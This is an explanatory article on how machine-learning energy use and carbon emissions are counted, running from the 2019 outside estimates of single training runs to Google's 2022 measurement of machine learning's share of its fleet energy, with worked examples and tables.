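# How companies account for the energy and carbon of all their machine-learning work

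## What is counted, and in which units

In machine learning, a program called a model learns its behaviour from data rather than from rules that a programmer wrote. Companies that make these models and run them for the public use electricity at every step. Power stations emit greenhouse gases to supply that electricity, and factories emit more to make the chips. A company can rarely work out the yearly energy and carbon of all its machine-learning work from an electricity bill, because the same data centres usually also store email, stream video and run payrolls.

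A company's *fleet total* is the energy or emissions of all machine-learning work on all of its machines over a stated period. Its size depends on the *measurement boundary*, the list of energy-using or emitting activities that a figure includes. The figures most people have come across cover less, such as the electricity used to train one well-known model or to produce one chatbot answer. Neither is enough to calculate the fleet total. The training figure leaves out the many earlier runs that did not end in a released model. The figure for one answer must be multiplied by the number of prompts, and the result still leaves out the energy used to make the model.

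### The work and the machines

Wu and Raghavendra (2022) divide the work at Meta into data, experimentation, training and inference. In the data stage, staff gather text, images or records of what users clicked, and computers clean it and turn it into numbers. Experimentation means trying out designs and settings, mostly on models that Meta won't release. The final training run produces the released version.

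Training works the same way in an experiment as in a final run. According to Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues (2025) in *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty in AI Training Energy*, a model typically starts with random internal weights, and the machines feed the training data through it, score its predictions, adjust the weights and repeat. *Model development* is all the computing done until the model is finished, including failed and abandoned runs. Inference, or *serving*, is the computing done afterwards, when the finished model answers users or feeds a product.

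Generating one answer takes far less energy than a training run. But a popular model answers questions around the clock for months, and the review *Toward Sustainable Generative AI* (2025) notes that the total can exceed the energy used for training. The carbon emissions from serving are also harder to reduce. An operator can schedule a training run for a region or an hour with low-carbon power, but a user who has just typed a question won't wait for cleaner power.

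Most machine-learning work runs on *accelerators*, chips built for machine-learning arithmetic. The most common are graphics processing units (GPUs), and Google designs its own, the tensor processing unit (TPU). Manufacturers mount several accelerators in one server with ordinary processors (CPUs), memory, network links and fans, and operators connect servers into clusters. A power figure "per accelerator" may cover the chip alone or include its share of the rest of the server, which makes the figure considerably higher.

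A hypothetical company owns 1,000 accelerators, with eight in each of its 125 servers. Half of the accelerators serve users all year, or 8,760 hours. The other half spend 1,000 hours, about six weeks, on one final training run and the remaining 7,760 hours on experiments. The company prepares its data on a few ordinary servers, which this example leaves out of its calculations for now.

### From machine-hours to tonnes

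Power is the rate at which a machine uses energy. A device that draws 1,000 watts, or one kilowatt, for an hour uses one kilowatt-hour (kWh). A thousand kilowatt-hours make a megawatt-hour (MWh), the convenient unit for a training run. A million megawatt-hours make a terawatt-hour (TWh), the unit for the largest companies. Google's data centres used 42 TWh in 2025, according to S&P Global (2026).

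Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2022), in *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink*, a paper from Google and the University of California, Berkeley, give the usual chain from machines to carbon:

energy = hours × number of processors × average power per processor × PUE

emissions = energy × carbon intensity

Here "processor" includes the rest of the server, such as memory and network links. Hours and processor counts come from a company's own logs. Outsiders tend to get average power wrong because the figure they can look up is the manufacturer's rating, and machines seldom run at it. Newkirk and colleagues used measurements of servers with eight Nvidia H100 GPUs, a model launched in 2022. Nvidia rates the whole server at 10.2 kW. It averaged 7.7 or 7.8 kW in the heaviest cases of large language model training, but 4.6 kW when training one image classifier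 on small batches, probably because the GPUs were often idle until data arrived from memory. Estimates based on the rating were off by 27 to 37%.

The same server drew 1.8 kW while switched on but doing no work. This is its *idle power*, and any additional power it draws while working is its *dynamic power*.

Dividing these measurements by eight and rounding gives the invented company about 1 kW for each busy accelerator and a little over 0.2 kW for each idle one. The final run keeps its accelerators busy throughout, so they average 1 kW. Suppose that accelerators used for experiments are busy three quarters of the time, because there are gaps between jobs, and that those used for serving are busy half the time, because demand falls at night. They then average roughly 0.8 kW and 0.6 kW respectively. Real servers do not simply switch between two power levels, but the simplification does no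 harm here.

*Power usage effectiveness* (PUE) is a data centre's total energy use divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. The Green Grid, an industry body, introduced it in 2007. At a PUE of 2.0, every watt of computing requires another watt for cooling and power distribution. *Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 1.52 across 644 operators' answers. The average fell from 2.50 in 2007 to 1.65 in 2014, then more slowly because old buildings stay in use. New data centres routinely reach 1.3 or lower where design and climate allow efficient cooling, and Google's *Driving sustainable innovation for society* reports a fleet-wide figure of 1.09 for 2025.

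PUE doesn't measure how much useful computing the servers do with their energy, or how much water the cooling takes. It also depends on where the meter sits. Fans inside a server count as computing equipment, and Nvidia's eight-GPU machine has twelve fan modules, so some cooling energy is counted as computing energy. The invented company has a fairly new building with a PUE of 1.3.

*Carbon intensity* is the amount of greenhouse gas emitted per unit of electricity, in grams of CO2e per kilowatt-hour. CO2e, or carbon dioxide equivalent, expresses methane, nitrous oxide and the other greenhouse gases as the amount of carbon dioxide with the same warming effect. Large amounts are measured in metric tons, or tonnes, of 1,000 kilograms (tCO2e).

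The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Summary Data* (2025) puts average US grid emissions for 2023 at 770.9 pounds per megawatt-hour, or about 350 grams per kilowatt-hour. Upstate New York has about 110 grams and Puerto Rico about 700. Countries vary just as widely. The International Energy Agency's *Electricity 2026* (2026) gives 2025 figures of 170 grams for the European Union, 530 for China, 695 for India and 435 for the world. These figures count only carbon dioxide. *Clean energy meets entire global demand growth as renewables overtake coal*, a Down To Earth article on a report by the think tank Ember, gives a world average of 458 grams of CO2e for the same year. The other gases included in CO2e probably explain part of the difference.

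A yearly average also hides differences between hours of the day. Patterson and colleagues show that in 2020, Google's site in Chile had a high share of carbon-free power from 6 a.m. to 8 p.m., but not at night.

The final run uses 1,000 hours × 500 accelerators × 1 kW = 500 MWh at the servers. Multiplying by 1.3 gives 650 MWh for the building, which is 228 tonnes at the American average of 0.35 tonnes per megawatt-hour. Using Nvidia's rating instead of 1 kW would give about 830 MWh for the building. The other stages are calculated in the same way.

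| Stage | Accelerator-hours | Average power | Energy, with PUE | Emissions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments | 3,880,000 | 0.8 kW | 4,035 MWh | 1,412 tCO2e | 50% |
| Final training run | 500,000 | 1.0 kW | 650 MWh | 228 tCO2e | 8% |
| Serving | 4,380,000 | 0.6 kW | 3,416 MWh | 1,196 tCO2e | 42% |
| Year's total | 8,760,000 | | about 8,100 MWh | 2,836 tCO2e | 100% |

Google's data centres use as much electricity as about 5,000 such companies. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021) puts the carbon emissions of a passenger jet's round trip between San Francisco and New York at about 180 tonnes. The invented company's annual emissions equal those of about 16 such round trips.

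The year's total was more than twelve times the final run's 650 MWh, but an outsider could not work out that multiplier from the run itself. The final run's share of the total also depends on the run's length. It was 8% here, but would have been 16% if the run had lasted 2,000 hours, with correspondingly less time for experiments.

The correct figure per prompt also depends on the boundary. If the company answered five billion prompts that year, each took about 0.7 watt-hours to serve, or 1.6 watt-hours including its share of the development work. The 2021 paper gives a simplified formula for a single model's emissions, which adds training energy to the number of queries times the energy per query, then multiplies the sum by carbon intensity. The formula has no separate term for experiments, so if only the final run counted as training, it would cover half of the invented company's energy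 for the year.

### Which emissions, and whose

Everything in the table is *operational*, meaning it comes from running the machines, mainly from generating their electricity. *Embodied* emissions come from making the hardware and buildings, and accountants spread them over the years the hardware and buildings are in use. *Beyond Efficiency* (Wu, Acun and colleagues, 2024) counts both kinds for AI, while the two Google papers count only operational emissions.

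Leaving out the emissions from making chips and buildings matters more when the electricity is cleaner. Newkirk and colleagues cite a life-cycle assessment of Google's TPUs in which operation caused 90% of all emissions, or 70% after the assessors credited contracts for zero-carbon power. Manufacturing emissions were the same in both cases but made up a larger share of the smaller total. At the 90% split, the invented company would have to add about 315 tonnes for its chips and buildings.

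Corporate climate reports sort emissions differently, by who causes them. Most follow the GHG Protocol, a set of accounting standards from a partnership that the World Resources Institute and the World Business Council for Sustainable Development convened in 1998. *Scope 1* covers a company's direct emissions, such as those from its own vehicles or backup generators. *Scope 2* covers emissions from generating the electricity, steam, heating and cooling it buys. *Scope 3* covers all other emissions from its supply chain and the use of its products, including the manufacture of the servers it buys. The protocol's basic corporate standard requires companies to report Scopes 1 and 2 and gives them some freedom over Scope 3. The invented company's 2,836 tonnes would fall under Scope 2 and its 315 tonnes under Scope 3. No scope is specific to machine learning, so a company can report all three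 in full without revealing how much of its emissions came from machine learning.

Scope 2 emissions can be calculated in two ways, and since 2015 GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Guidance* has required companies to report both figures wherever electricity contracts carry information about emissions. The *location-based* method multiplies the electricity a company uses by the grid's average emissions per unit of electricity. The *market-based* method uses the emissions of the electricity the company has contracted for, for example through a direct agreement with a wind farm or through certificates bought separately from the power. For electricity without such a contract, the company is supposed to use the "residual mix", the average for generation that nobody has claimed.

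If the invented company bought wind certificates for all 8,100 MWh, it would report 2,836 tonnes under the location-based method and zero under the market-based method, although its machines and their work would be unchanged. These rules are being revised. According to GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary* (2026), the organisation's standards board asked for further work on the market-based method in July 2026, so the 2015 version still applies for now.

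### Counting from below and from above

A company can calculate the total energy used by its machine-learning work by recording the hours, machines and power each job uses, then adding up the energy for all jobs. Alternatively, it can meter its machines and work out how much of the measured energy went to machine learning.

Summing the energy of individual jobs tends to miss the energy used between them. If the invented company's logs cover only busy accelerators, they record 5.6 million accelerator-hours at 1 kW, which comes to 7,280 MWh after multiplying by PUE. This leaves out the tenth of the total that comes from idle power, which no job's record includes. Leaving out PUE as well would lower the figure to 5,600 MWh.

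The software for measuring single jobs also has gaps. In *How to Estimate Carbon Footprint When Training Deep Learning Models?*, Bouza Heguerte, Bugeau and Lannelongue (2023) compared seven tools on the same two training tasks, checking them against wattmeters on some of the machines. Most of the tools ignore storage and network equipment, on the grounds that these add little during a single job. Two leave out memory, and one of those also leaves out the CPU. The tools also differ in how they treat idle power.

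Overcounting is just as easy. Several tools measure the power of the whole machine and attribute all of it to the job under study. This is reasonable when the server runs only one job, but if two jobs share the server and each is assigned the full reading, the total counts the machine twice.

Top-down metering includes idle hours and jobs that nobody logged, but the company must decide what counts as machine learning and how to divide the energy of shared machines. Patterson and colleagues used this method for Google in their 2022 paper. They measured all TPUs and GPUs in Google's data centres, along with their dedicated servers and network equipment, and added the CPU time spent in software libraries for inference. They note that the total is likely to be too high, because other programs also use some of those libraries and some of the GPUs were drawing graphics. They add that it may count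 some CPUs twice, once as hosts of the accelerators and once through the libraries.

Their list has no entry for ordinary servers that prepare training data. A count based on such a list would also omit the invented company's few data servers, unless someone added them.

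## 2019 to 2021: estimating single training runs from outside

In *Misinformation by Omission*, Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues (2025) examined 754 notable machine-learning models released between 2010 and early 2025. They found no direct report of energy use or emissions for any model released before 2019. The first widely read figures came from outsiders, who estimated them from research papers and measurements on their own machines.

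### The 2019 estimates

In *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (2019), Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum of the University of Massachusetts Amherst estimated the energy use and carbon emissions of training several well-known natural language processing (NLP) models. They ran publicly available code for each model on their own GPUs for up to a day and repeatedly sampled the power that the GPUs, processor and memory drew. A day was long enough to find the average power but not to finish training, so they took the number of chips and the training hours from the developers' papers. They multiplied the resulting energy estimate by a PUE of 1.58, the global average for 2018, and then by average US emissions of 0.954 pounds (433 grams) per kilowatt-hour.

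Most of the estimates were small. Google had trained the larger version of its translation model, Transformer, on eight P100 GPUs for 84 hours, which used an estimated 201 kWh and emitted 87 kilograms of CO2e. Training BERT, another Google language model, on 64 GPUs used an estimated 1,500 kWh and emitted about 650 kilograms, less than one passenger's share of the emissions from a return flight between New York and San Francisco.

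Strubell and colleagues also added up every training job in one of their own projects, which they said nobody had done before in NLP. The project produced a model that analyses the grammar of sentences. Over 172 days they ran 4,789 jobs, lasting from three minutes (a crash) to nine days. The logs total 239,942 GPU-hours, equivalent to 58 GPUs running continuously for the whole period. That is an average of 50 hours per job, though the paper gives 52. Training the model once took 120 GPU-hours and emitted 39 pounds (18 kilograms) of CO2e. The whole project emitted 78,468 pounds (nearly 36 tonnes), about 2,000 times as much.

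This is probably the most reliable figure in the paper because it is based on the researchers' own logs, whereas the figure that became famous was for other people's work.

In a *neural architecture search*, a program generates many designs for a model, trains each for a while and keeps the best. The Google researchers So, Liang and Le had used one to improve on the Transformer, producing the Evolved Transformer. They reported that the search tried 15,000 designs in 979 million training steps, each of which processed one batch of text. Strubell and colleagues assumed that each step took as long as a step of the larger Transformer on eight P100 GPUs, so the search would have taken 274,120 hours on eight GPUs, or about 2.2 million GPU-hours. They estimated that it would have used 656 MWh and emitted 626,155 pounds (284 tonnes) of CO2e, about five times what an average American car emits in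 its lifetime, including fuel.

### From 284 tonnes to 3.2

Patterson and colleagues published a correction in their 2021 paper. Their team included everyone who had carried out the search, so they knew which machines it ran on and what each step involved.

Most of the error came from overestimating the size of the task. To save time and money, the Google researchers had run the search on a *proxy task*, a small stand-in for the real one, and scaled up only the winning designs. The candidates were about the size of the smaller Transformer, which takes 2.3 times less computing per step. They also processed an eighth as much text per step, so they needed one GPU instead of eight. Together these differences made the 2019 estimate 18.7 times too high. Correcting for them, while keeping the assumed GPUs and data centre, lowers the estimate to 15.2 tonnes.

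The remaining factor of about five came from the chips and the data centre. Google had used its own TPUs, which did the same work in less than a third of the time at slightly higher power, reducing energy use by a factor of 3.3. The data centre in Georgia had a PUE of 1.10 instead of 1.58. In their 2022 paper, Patterson and colleagues also list carbon intensity as a cause, but by their earlier figures it made almost no difference, because Georgia's electricity was about as carbon-intensive as the American average that month.

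| What is calculated | Chip-hours | Energy | Emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search as estimated in 2019 | 2.2 million (GPU) | 656 MWh | 284 tCO2e |
| Search with the small tasks actually used | 118,000 (GPU) | 35 MWh | 15.2 tCO2e |
| Search as run on TPUs in Georgia | 32,600 (TPU) | 7.5 MWh | 3.2 tCO2e |
| One training run of the resulting model, on TPUs in Iowa | 120 (TPU) | 0.03 MWh | 0.014 tCO2e |

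The estimate was therefore 88 times the search's actual emissions. The 2019 paper lacked only one number needed for a much closer estimate. One row of its results lists the search at 32,623 hours on a TPU, almost exactly what Google later reported, but the emissions column is blank because Google had not published the chip's power draw. Google later measured it at 208 watts, including the chip's share of the server. With that figure, the 2019 method would have given an estimate of about 4.6 tonnes, even assuming an average data centre and the average grid.

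Some of the outsiders' errors were underestimates. Strubell and colleagues had estimated that a P100 and its share of the server drew 189 watts. Google measured 296 watts on the larger Transformer, partly because it also counted fans, power supplies and network switches.

Accounts differ on how much the outside researchers were to blame. In *Rethinking Concerns About AI's Energy Use*, a report for policymakers, Daniel Castro (2024) of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, called the estimate "wildly incorrect" and blamed the researchers' false assumptions. Patterson and colleagues were milder, calling the error understandable given the researchers' lack of access to internal information. They conceded that the details needed for an accurate estimate were scattered over several subsections of the search paper. Their view seems fairer. A more careful reader could have found the proxy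 task, which accounts for the factor of 18.7, but not the power of a TPU.

### A search mistaken for a training run

A separate mistake, treating the 284 tonnes as the emissions of a single training run, spread further than the figure itself. MIT Technology Review (2019) covered the paper under a headline about training "a single AI model", although the article explained that the large figure was for architecture search and that BERT's was about 1,400 pounds. According to Luccioni and colleagues, who included Emma Strubell, the paper was meant for specialists who would understand the scope of the estimate. Then one of its authors posted the table with the car comparison on Twitter, and other outlets picked it up.

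Researchers made the same mistake. *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, 2020) listed the Evolved Transformer alongside ordinary training runs as an "extreme example" that took more than 2 million GPU hours and cost millions of dollars. Patterson and colleagues answered that training the model takes 120 TPU-hours, costs $40 and emits 2.4 kilograms. By that figure, the 284-tonne estimate is about 120,000 times too high for training the model.

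That factor is about six times larger because of how Google counts its electricity. The 2.4 kilograms is a net figure, which credits Google for clean power bought on the same grid in the same hours. Without the credit, the run in Iowa emitted 14.3 kilograms, and the error falls to a factor of about 20,000. Comparing energy alone, 656 MWh against 30 kWh, gives a similar factor of about 22,000.

Researchers also disagreed about whether architecture search is wasteful. Strubell and colleagues pointed out that this search cost at least $150,000 in rented computing and improved translation by just 0.1 points on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality. Patterson and colleagues replied that a search happens once for a given type of problem and that anyone can reuse the result. They compared it to designing an efficient light bulb on a supercomputer, where nobody would count the whole simulation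 against every bulb sold. Google used the Evolved Transformer in a chatbot called Meena, and Patterson and colleagues calculate that this saved 48.5 tonnes, 15 times what the search had emitted. On translation, the new design had used 25% less energy than the old one. Applying that percentage to Meena gives a saving of about 32 tonnes, still ten times the search's emissions.

The argument matters for a single model because someone has to decide how much of the search to attribute to it. It matters much less for a fleet total, which counts the search once, in the year it ran, and reflects any savings as lower energy use afterwards.

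### The first figures from inside

The 2021 paper also gave the energy use and emissions from training five large language models, four of them Google's. Strubell had suggested adding them, according to the acknowledgements.

| Model | Developer | Chips and days | Energy | Emissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GShard-600B | Google | 1,024 TPUs, 3.1 days | 24 MWh | 4.8 tCO2e |
| T5 | Google | 512 TPUs, 20 days | 86 MWh | 47 tCO2e |
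| Switch Transformer | Google | 1,024 TPUs, 27 days | 179 MWh | 72 tCO2e |
| Meena | Google | 1,024 TPUs, 30 days | 232 MWh | 96 tCO2e |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 10,000 GPUs, 14.8 days | 1,287 MWh | 552 tCO2e |

These emissions don't account for Google's clean-power purchases, which would lower GShard's to 4.3 tonnes and Switch Transformer's to 59. A model's size is a poor guide to its energy use. GShard has 619 billion parameters, the adjustable weights inside a model, and GPT-3 has 175 billion, yet GPT-3 took more than 50 times as much energy to train. GShard uses only a small fraction of its parameters on each piece of text, while GPT-3 uses all of them.

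For its own models, Google measured power and speed and knew the exact training times. It calculated the GPT-3 figure from several sources. OpenAI had published the total computation for the run, 3.14 × 10²³ arithmetic operations. It also told the Google team privately that its V100 GPUs had averaged 24.6 trillion operations per second at 330 watts each, in a data centre with a PUE of 1.10. Dividing the total by the speed gives about 3.5 million GPU-hours, and multiplying by power and PUE gives 1,287 MWh. The figure of 10,000 GPUs comes from an Nvidia press release and does not affect the result, since half as many would have taken twice as long. The emissions are less certain than the energy, because Patterson and colleagues used the US average carbon intensity for the Microsoft data centre where OpenAI trained the model.

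An earlier outside estimate for GPT-3 was far too low. *Carbontracker* (Anthony, Kanding and Selvan, 2020) presented a tool for measuring the energy of training runs and used GPT-3 as an example of the growing demand for computing. It put GPT-3's training at 28,000 GPU-days and about 189 MWh, a seventh of the later figure. The calculation used the GPUs' peak speed of about 125 trillion operations per second, but in practice they ran at a fifth of that.

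The errors of 7 and 88 times arose because the outsiders did not know what the machines had been doing, not because of the arithmetic. Someone who knows the hardware, the hours and the location can expect an estimate to be accurate within a factor of two or three. Patterson and colleagues compared two online calculators with their own results for the models they had studied. One gave between 0.53 and 1.64 times their figures and the other between 0.91 and 2.42 times. Bouza Heguerte and colleagues cite an earlier comparison of six tools whose estimates differed by a factor of two.

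Companies know how much energy their own training runs use, which gives them an advantage in any argument about the numbers. They can correct an outsider's estimate when it is embarrassingly high, and nobody outside can check the wattage they supply. They have no obvious reason to correct an estimate that is too low, although OpenAI did provide the data for GPT-3. Both camps called for similar disclosure. Patterson and colleagues wanted developers to publish energy and emissions with their papers, and even Castro, who harshly criticized the 2019 estimate, called for energy transparency standards for AI models.

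According to Luccioni and colleagues, the share of notable models whose developers directly published some environmental data peaked at 10% in 2022 and then fell sharply. In April 2025, they examined 100 news articles about ChatGPT's energy consumption and found that 9% still repeated the car comparison as a fact about training language models, despite the correction.

By then the 2019 estimate was often too low for the largest models. Google reported 1,248 tonnes for training its Gemma 2 models, over four times the estimate, and Meta reported 11,390 tonnes for its Llama 3.1 models, over 40 times the estimate. Each figure covers a family of models rather than a single run. The 2019 calculation was still wrong, because it was about a particular search and overstated that search's emissions. But training GPT-3 had already emitted hundreds of tonnes in 2020.

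### What a correct figure still leaves out

Patterson and colleagues agreed with Strubell that the final training run accounts for only part of the energy used to develop a model, and said that Google was building an internal tool to record the energy of the whole process. The multiplier of 2,000 from the grammar project would be far too high for a model like GPT-3, because nobody can afford to repeat a run of that size thousands of times. Developers of large models probably experiment on smaller versions instead. In one Google project that the paper mentions, exploration took about as much computing as the final run. Patterson and colleagues hoped that such cases would eventually yield rules of thumb, but warned that outsiders could not verify what a company said about its preliminary work.

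These estimates also leave out serving. The 2021 paper cites an Nvidia estimate that serving made up 80 to 90% of machine-learning work, and a similar claim by Amazon's cloud business. Suppose a model uses 10% of its energy for training and 90% for serving. A new design that doubles the training energy but cuts serving energy by a fifth would lower the total by 8%, yet someone looking only at training would conclude that the model used twice as much energy.

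Schwartz, Dodge and colleagues (2019) asked for a wider count in *Green AI*, a month after Strubell and colleagues published their estimates. They wanted papers to state the "price tag" of developing, training and running a model, but this would still have covered only one model at a time. GPT-3's training was only about 0.012% of Microsoft's energy use in 2020, so a list of such runs, however accurate, could not show how much of a company's electricity went to machine learning.

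## 2022: Google measures machine learning's share of its energy

Google published the first company-wide figure in February 2022. *Good News About the Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training* (Patterson, 2022), a post on the company's research blog, reported that machine learning had used between 10% and 15% of Google's energy in each of the previous three years. Patterson and colleagues describe the measurement in a paper published that July in the magazine *Computer*. They call it the first report from a "hyperscaler", a company with very large cloud data centres, of the percentage of its energy used to train and serve models. Eight of the ten authors worked for Google, so they could use meters and records that no outsider had.

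### Metering the accelerators and estimating the rest

The researchers measured the energy used by Google's TPUs and GPUs and the equipment dedicated to them. Nearly all of Google's training and most of its serving ran on these chips, and the researchers could tell training jobs from serving jobs.

The rest of the serving ran on CPUs in servers that also did other work, so no meter could isolate its energy use. The researchers used Google-Wide Profiling, which samples the code running on Google's servers, to find how much CPU time went to the software libraries that programs call to run a trained model. They converted that time into energy using sensors that measure server power. They left out training done only on CPUs because Google did too little of it to matter. The totals include data-centre overheads such as cooling.

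Converting CPU time into energy requires a rule for idle power, and Patterson and colleagues don't say which one they used. Suppose a server draws 200 watts when idle and 400 when fully busy, and spends 10% of its CPU time on machine learning and 40% on other programs. It draws about 300 watts on average. Counting only the extra power that machine learning draws gives 20 watts, while assigning it a fifth of the total, based on its share of the busy time, gives 60. The choice affects only the serving that ran on CPUs, but they don't report how large that part was.

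The researchers made the calculation in retrospect, for one week in April of 2019, 2020 and 2021.

### A steady share of a growing total

Machine learning used 10 to 15% of Google's energy in each of the three weeks. About three fifths of that, or 6 to 9% of the company's energy, went to serving, and two fifths, or 4 to 6%, went to training. The training share covers research, development and testing as well as production, so it includes experiments that figures for final training runs leave out.

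Google's three fifths is well below the 80 to 90% that Nvidia and Amazon had given for serving. Their estimates described workload or customer demand, not metered energy. Google also probably does more research than most companies that rent its competitors' machines.

Patterson and colleagues give no total in terawatt-hours, but readers can estimate one from Google's electricity use, which was 12.2 TWh in 2019, 15.4 TWh in 2020 and 18.3 TWh in 2021. For 2020, machine learning's 10 to 15% share comes to between 1.5 and 2.3 TWh. Another comparison in the paper suggests that the total was near the upper end. The researchers estimate that machine learning on all the world's mobile phones uses at most 0.6 to 0.9 TWh a year, and that Google's servers used three to four times as much for machine learning in 2020. That implies roughly 2.4 TWh, or as much as 300 of the invented companies from the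 first section. In their preprint, they used a lower estimate for phones, 0.4 TWh, and a multiple of six, which also gives 2.4 TWh.

The researchers don't convert the total into carbon either. At 0.429 tonnes of CO2e per megawatt-hour, the average they cite for data centres in 2020, 1.5 to 2.3 TWh would have caused roughly 0.7 to 1 million tonnes of emissions. The true figure depends on which of Google's sites did the work. They also note that some people would count the emissions as zero, because Google has bought enough renewable energy each year since 2017 to match all its use.

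They took the stable share as a strong sign that machine learning's energy use was "not skyrocketing". This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because Google's total energy use grew by half between 2019 and 2021, and machine learning's use would have grown by half too if its share had stayed exactly the same. The published range of 10% to 15% is also wide enough to fit both no growth (1.83 TWh in both years), if the share fell from 15% to 10%, and growth of 125%, if it rose from 10% to 15%.

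### Most of the arithmetic, little of the energy

Machine learning accounted for 70 to 80% of the floating-point operations at Google in those years. A floating-point operation is one addition or multiplication of numbers with fractional parts, and developers commonly describe the size of a training run by the number of these operations. Estimating machine learning's share of Google's energy from its share of these operations would have given a figure about five to eight times too high.

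One reason is that arithmetic uses much less energy than fetching data from memory. Patterson and colleagues cite figures of about 1,300 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for a fetch from a computer's main memory and 0.21 picojoules for a 16-bit floating-point operation. A program would have to perform about 6,000 operations per fetch for the arithmetic to use as much energy as the memory. Neural networks mostly multiply big tables of numbers, so a chip can use each number many times after fetching it. Engineers also find it much easier to add arithmetic units to an accelerator than to speed up its memory. *Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning*, a set of slides by Patterson from September 2022, likewise emphasizes memory over the number of floating-point operations.

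The other reason is that the rest of Google's work, such as searching an index, delivering email and storing video, needs few floating-point operations but still keeps processors, memory and disks running. By Google's percentages, this work used between 13 and 36 times as much energy per floating-point operation as machine learning did. That doesn't mean it was wasteful, because floating-point arithmetic was not its main purpose.

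The gap matters for anyone who wants a substitute for measured energy. In *Green AI*, Schwartz and colleagues had recommended counting floating-point operations because energy and carbon are hard for researchers to measure. Patterson and colleagues object that the count can be misleading. In one Google project, an automated search found models that ran faster than the alternatives even though they needed 2.4 times as many operations.

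### Errors in both directions

The errors that Patterson and colleagues admit (double-counted CPUs, libraries with other uses and GPUs drawing graphics) all make the share too high.

They don't discuss using one week to represent a year. The preprint says that the percentages refer to Google's energy "for that week", but the published version drops those words, and the blog post refers to whole years. Single training runs are unlikely to have distorted the result. In an average week of 2020, Google's training would have used 12,000 to 18,000 MWh. A run like GPT-3's, which took 1,287 MWh over about two weeks, would have added about 600 MWh a week. Seasonal changes are a bigger concern, because cooling takes more energy in summer and people search, shop and watch videos more at some times of year than at others. Three weeks in April, one from each year, can't show these changes, although using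 the same month makes the years easier to compare.

Two omissions make the share too low: the ordinary servers that store and prepare training data, and the network between them and the accelerators.

The count of all TPUs and GPUs presumably includes those that Google rents to cloud customers. If so, it covers other companies' machine learning as well as Google's own. Google published neither the energy readings nor the split between accelerators and CPUs, so outsiders cannot work out how much any of these errors matters.

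### One large model against the whole fleet

Patterson and colleagues compare the company's total with the training of GLaM, which they call the largest natural language model trained in 2021. GLaM has about 1.2 trillion parameters but uses no more than 8% of them on each piece of text. Training took 144 accelerator-years, or 1.26 million chip-hours. In *GLaM*, Du and colleagues (2021) report a measured power of 326 watts per chip, including its share of the rest of the system, and a PUE of 1.11. Multiplying the chip-hours by the power per chip and the PUE gives 456 MWh.

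According to Patterson and colleagues, the run used about 0.004% of Google's annual energy. Machine learning as a whole took 10 to 15%, so the run used about 1/2,500 to 1/3,750 of Google's machine-learning energy for a year. Training took two fifths of that machine-learning energy, or 4 to 6% of Google's total, so the run used about 1/1,000 to 1/1,500 of the year's training energy.

The 0.004% doesn't quite match the paper's other numbers. The researchers put Google's energy use in 2020 at 15.4 TWh, and 456 MWh is 0.003% of that. They may have divided by the 2019 total, which gives 0.004% after rounding. Patterson and colleagues had used that total for the same purpose in their 2021 paper. The 2021 total is the most suitable, because Google trained GLaM in August and September of that year.

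| Basis | GLaM as a share of Google's energy | Of its machine learning | Of its training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage as published | 0.004% | 1/2,500 to 1/3,750 | 1/1,000 to 1/1,500 |
| 456 MWh out of 15.4 TWh (2020) | 0.0030% | 1/3,400 to 1/5,100 | 1/1,350 to 1/2,000 |
| 456 MWh out of 18.3 TWh (2021) | 0.0025% | 1/4,000 to 1/6,000 | 1/1,600 to 1/2,400 |

On any of these bases, all of Google's training work used as much energy in less than nine hours as GLaM did in its entire run. The large models GShard, T5, Switch Transformer, Meena and GLaM together used 977 MWh over about two years, between 0.1 and 0.2% of the energy that Google used for training in 2020 alone.

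The paper doesn't break down the remaining 99.8%. Most of it probably went to the experiments and to the many smaller models that Google's services for billions of users relied on. These models did jobs such as ranking search results and choosing advertisements, and developers have to retrain such models as the world changes. A list of the famous language models of the time would have missed nearly all the energy Google used for training and all the energy it used for serving.

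The same calculation is impossible for GPT-3, because no one has published what percentage of Microsoft's energy went to machine learning in 2020.

### The forecast that training's footprint would shrink

The paper's title, *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink*, is a forecast for the decade to 2030. Patterson and colleagues were responding to much gloomier calculations. In 2021, Thompson and colleagues had extrapolated that training an image-recognition model with a 5% error rate would cost $100 billion and emit as much carbon as New York City does in a month. Patterson and colleagues also quote a think tank's calculation that, if the trend in computing continued, the largest model of 2026 would cost more to train than the GDP of the United States. Both calculations were part of an argument that such growth could not last, but Patterson and colleagues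 objected that the calculations left out improvements in models and hardware.

Their own forecast rests on four practices, which they call the 4Ms:

- *Model*: choosing an efficient design, such as one that uses only part of its parameters at a time, cuts computation by a factor of 5 to 10.
- *Machine*: using chips built for machine learning improves performance per watt by a factor of 2 to 5.
- *Mechanisation*: moving from a company's own server room to a large cloud data centre cuts energy by a factor of 1.4 to 2.
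- *Map*: choosing a place with clean electricity cuts emissions by a factor of 5 to 10. In 2020, the share of carbon-free energy at Google's sites ranged from 4% in Singapore to 94% in Finland, and within the United States from 19% in Nevada to 93% in Iowa.

Patterson and colleagues say that the practices together can reduce energy by up to 100 times and emissions by up to 1,000 times. These figures come from multiplying the highest numbers in the ranges. Multiplying the lowest numbers gives reductions of 14 times for energy and 70 times for emissions.

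One example starts with the 2017 Transformer, trained on P100 GPUs in an average data centre using electricity of average carbon intensity. It then replaces one element at a time, ending with Google's 2021 Primer model, which reaches the same quality.

| Change | Improvement | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Primer instead of the Transformer | 4.2 times | 4.2 |
| TPU v4 instead of the P100 | 13.7 times | 57 |
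| A Google data centre instead of an average one | 1.4 times | 83 |
| Oklahoma instead of the average location | 9 times | 747 |

The first three changes reduce energy, and the last reduces only the carbon per unit of energy. The second example, GLaM, outperformed GPT-3 with 2.8 times less energy and, because Google trained it in Oklahoma, about 14 times lower emissions.

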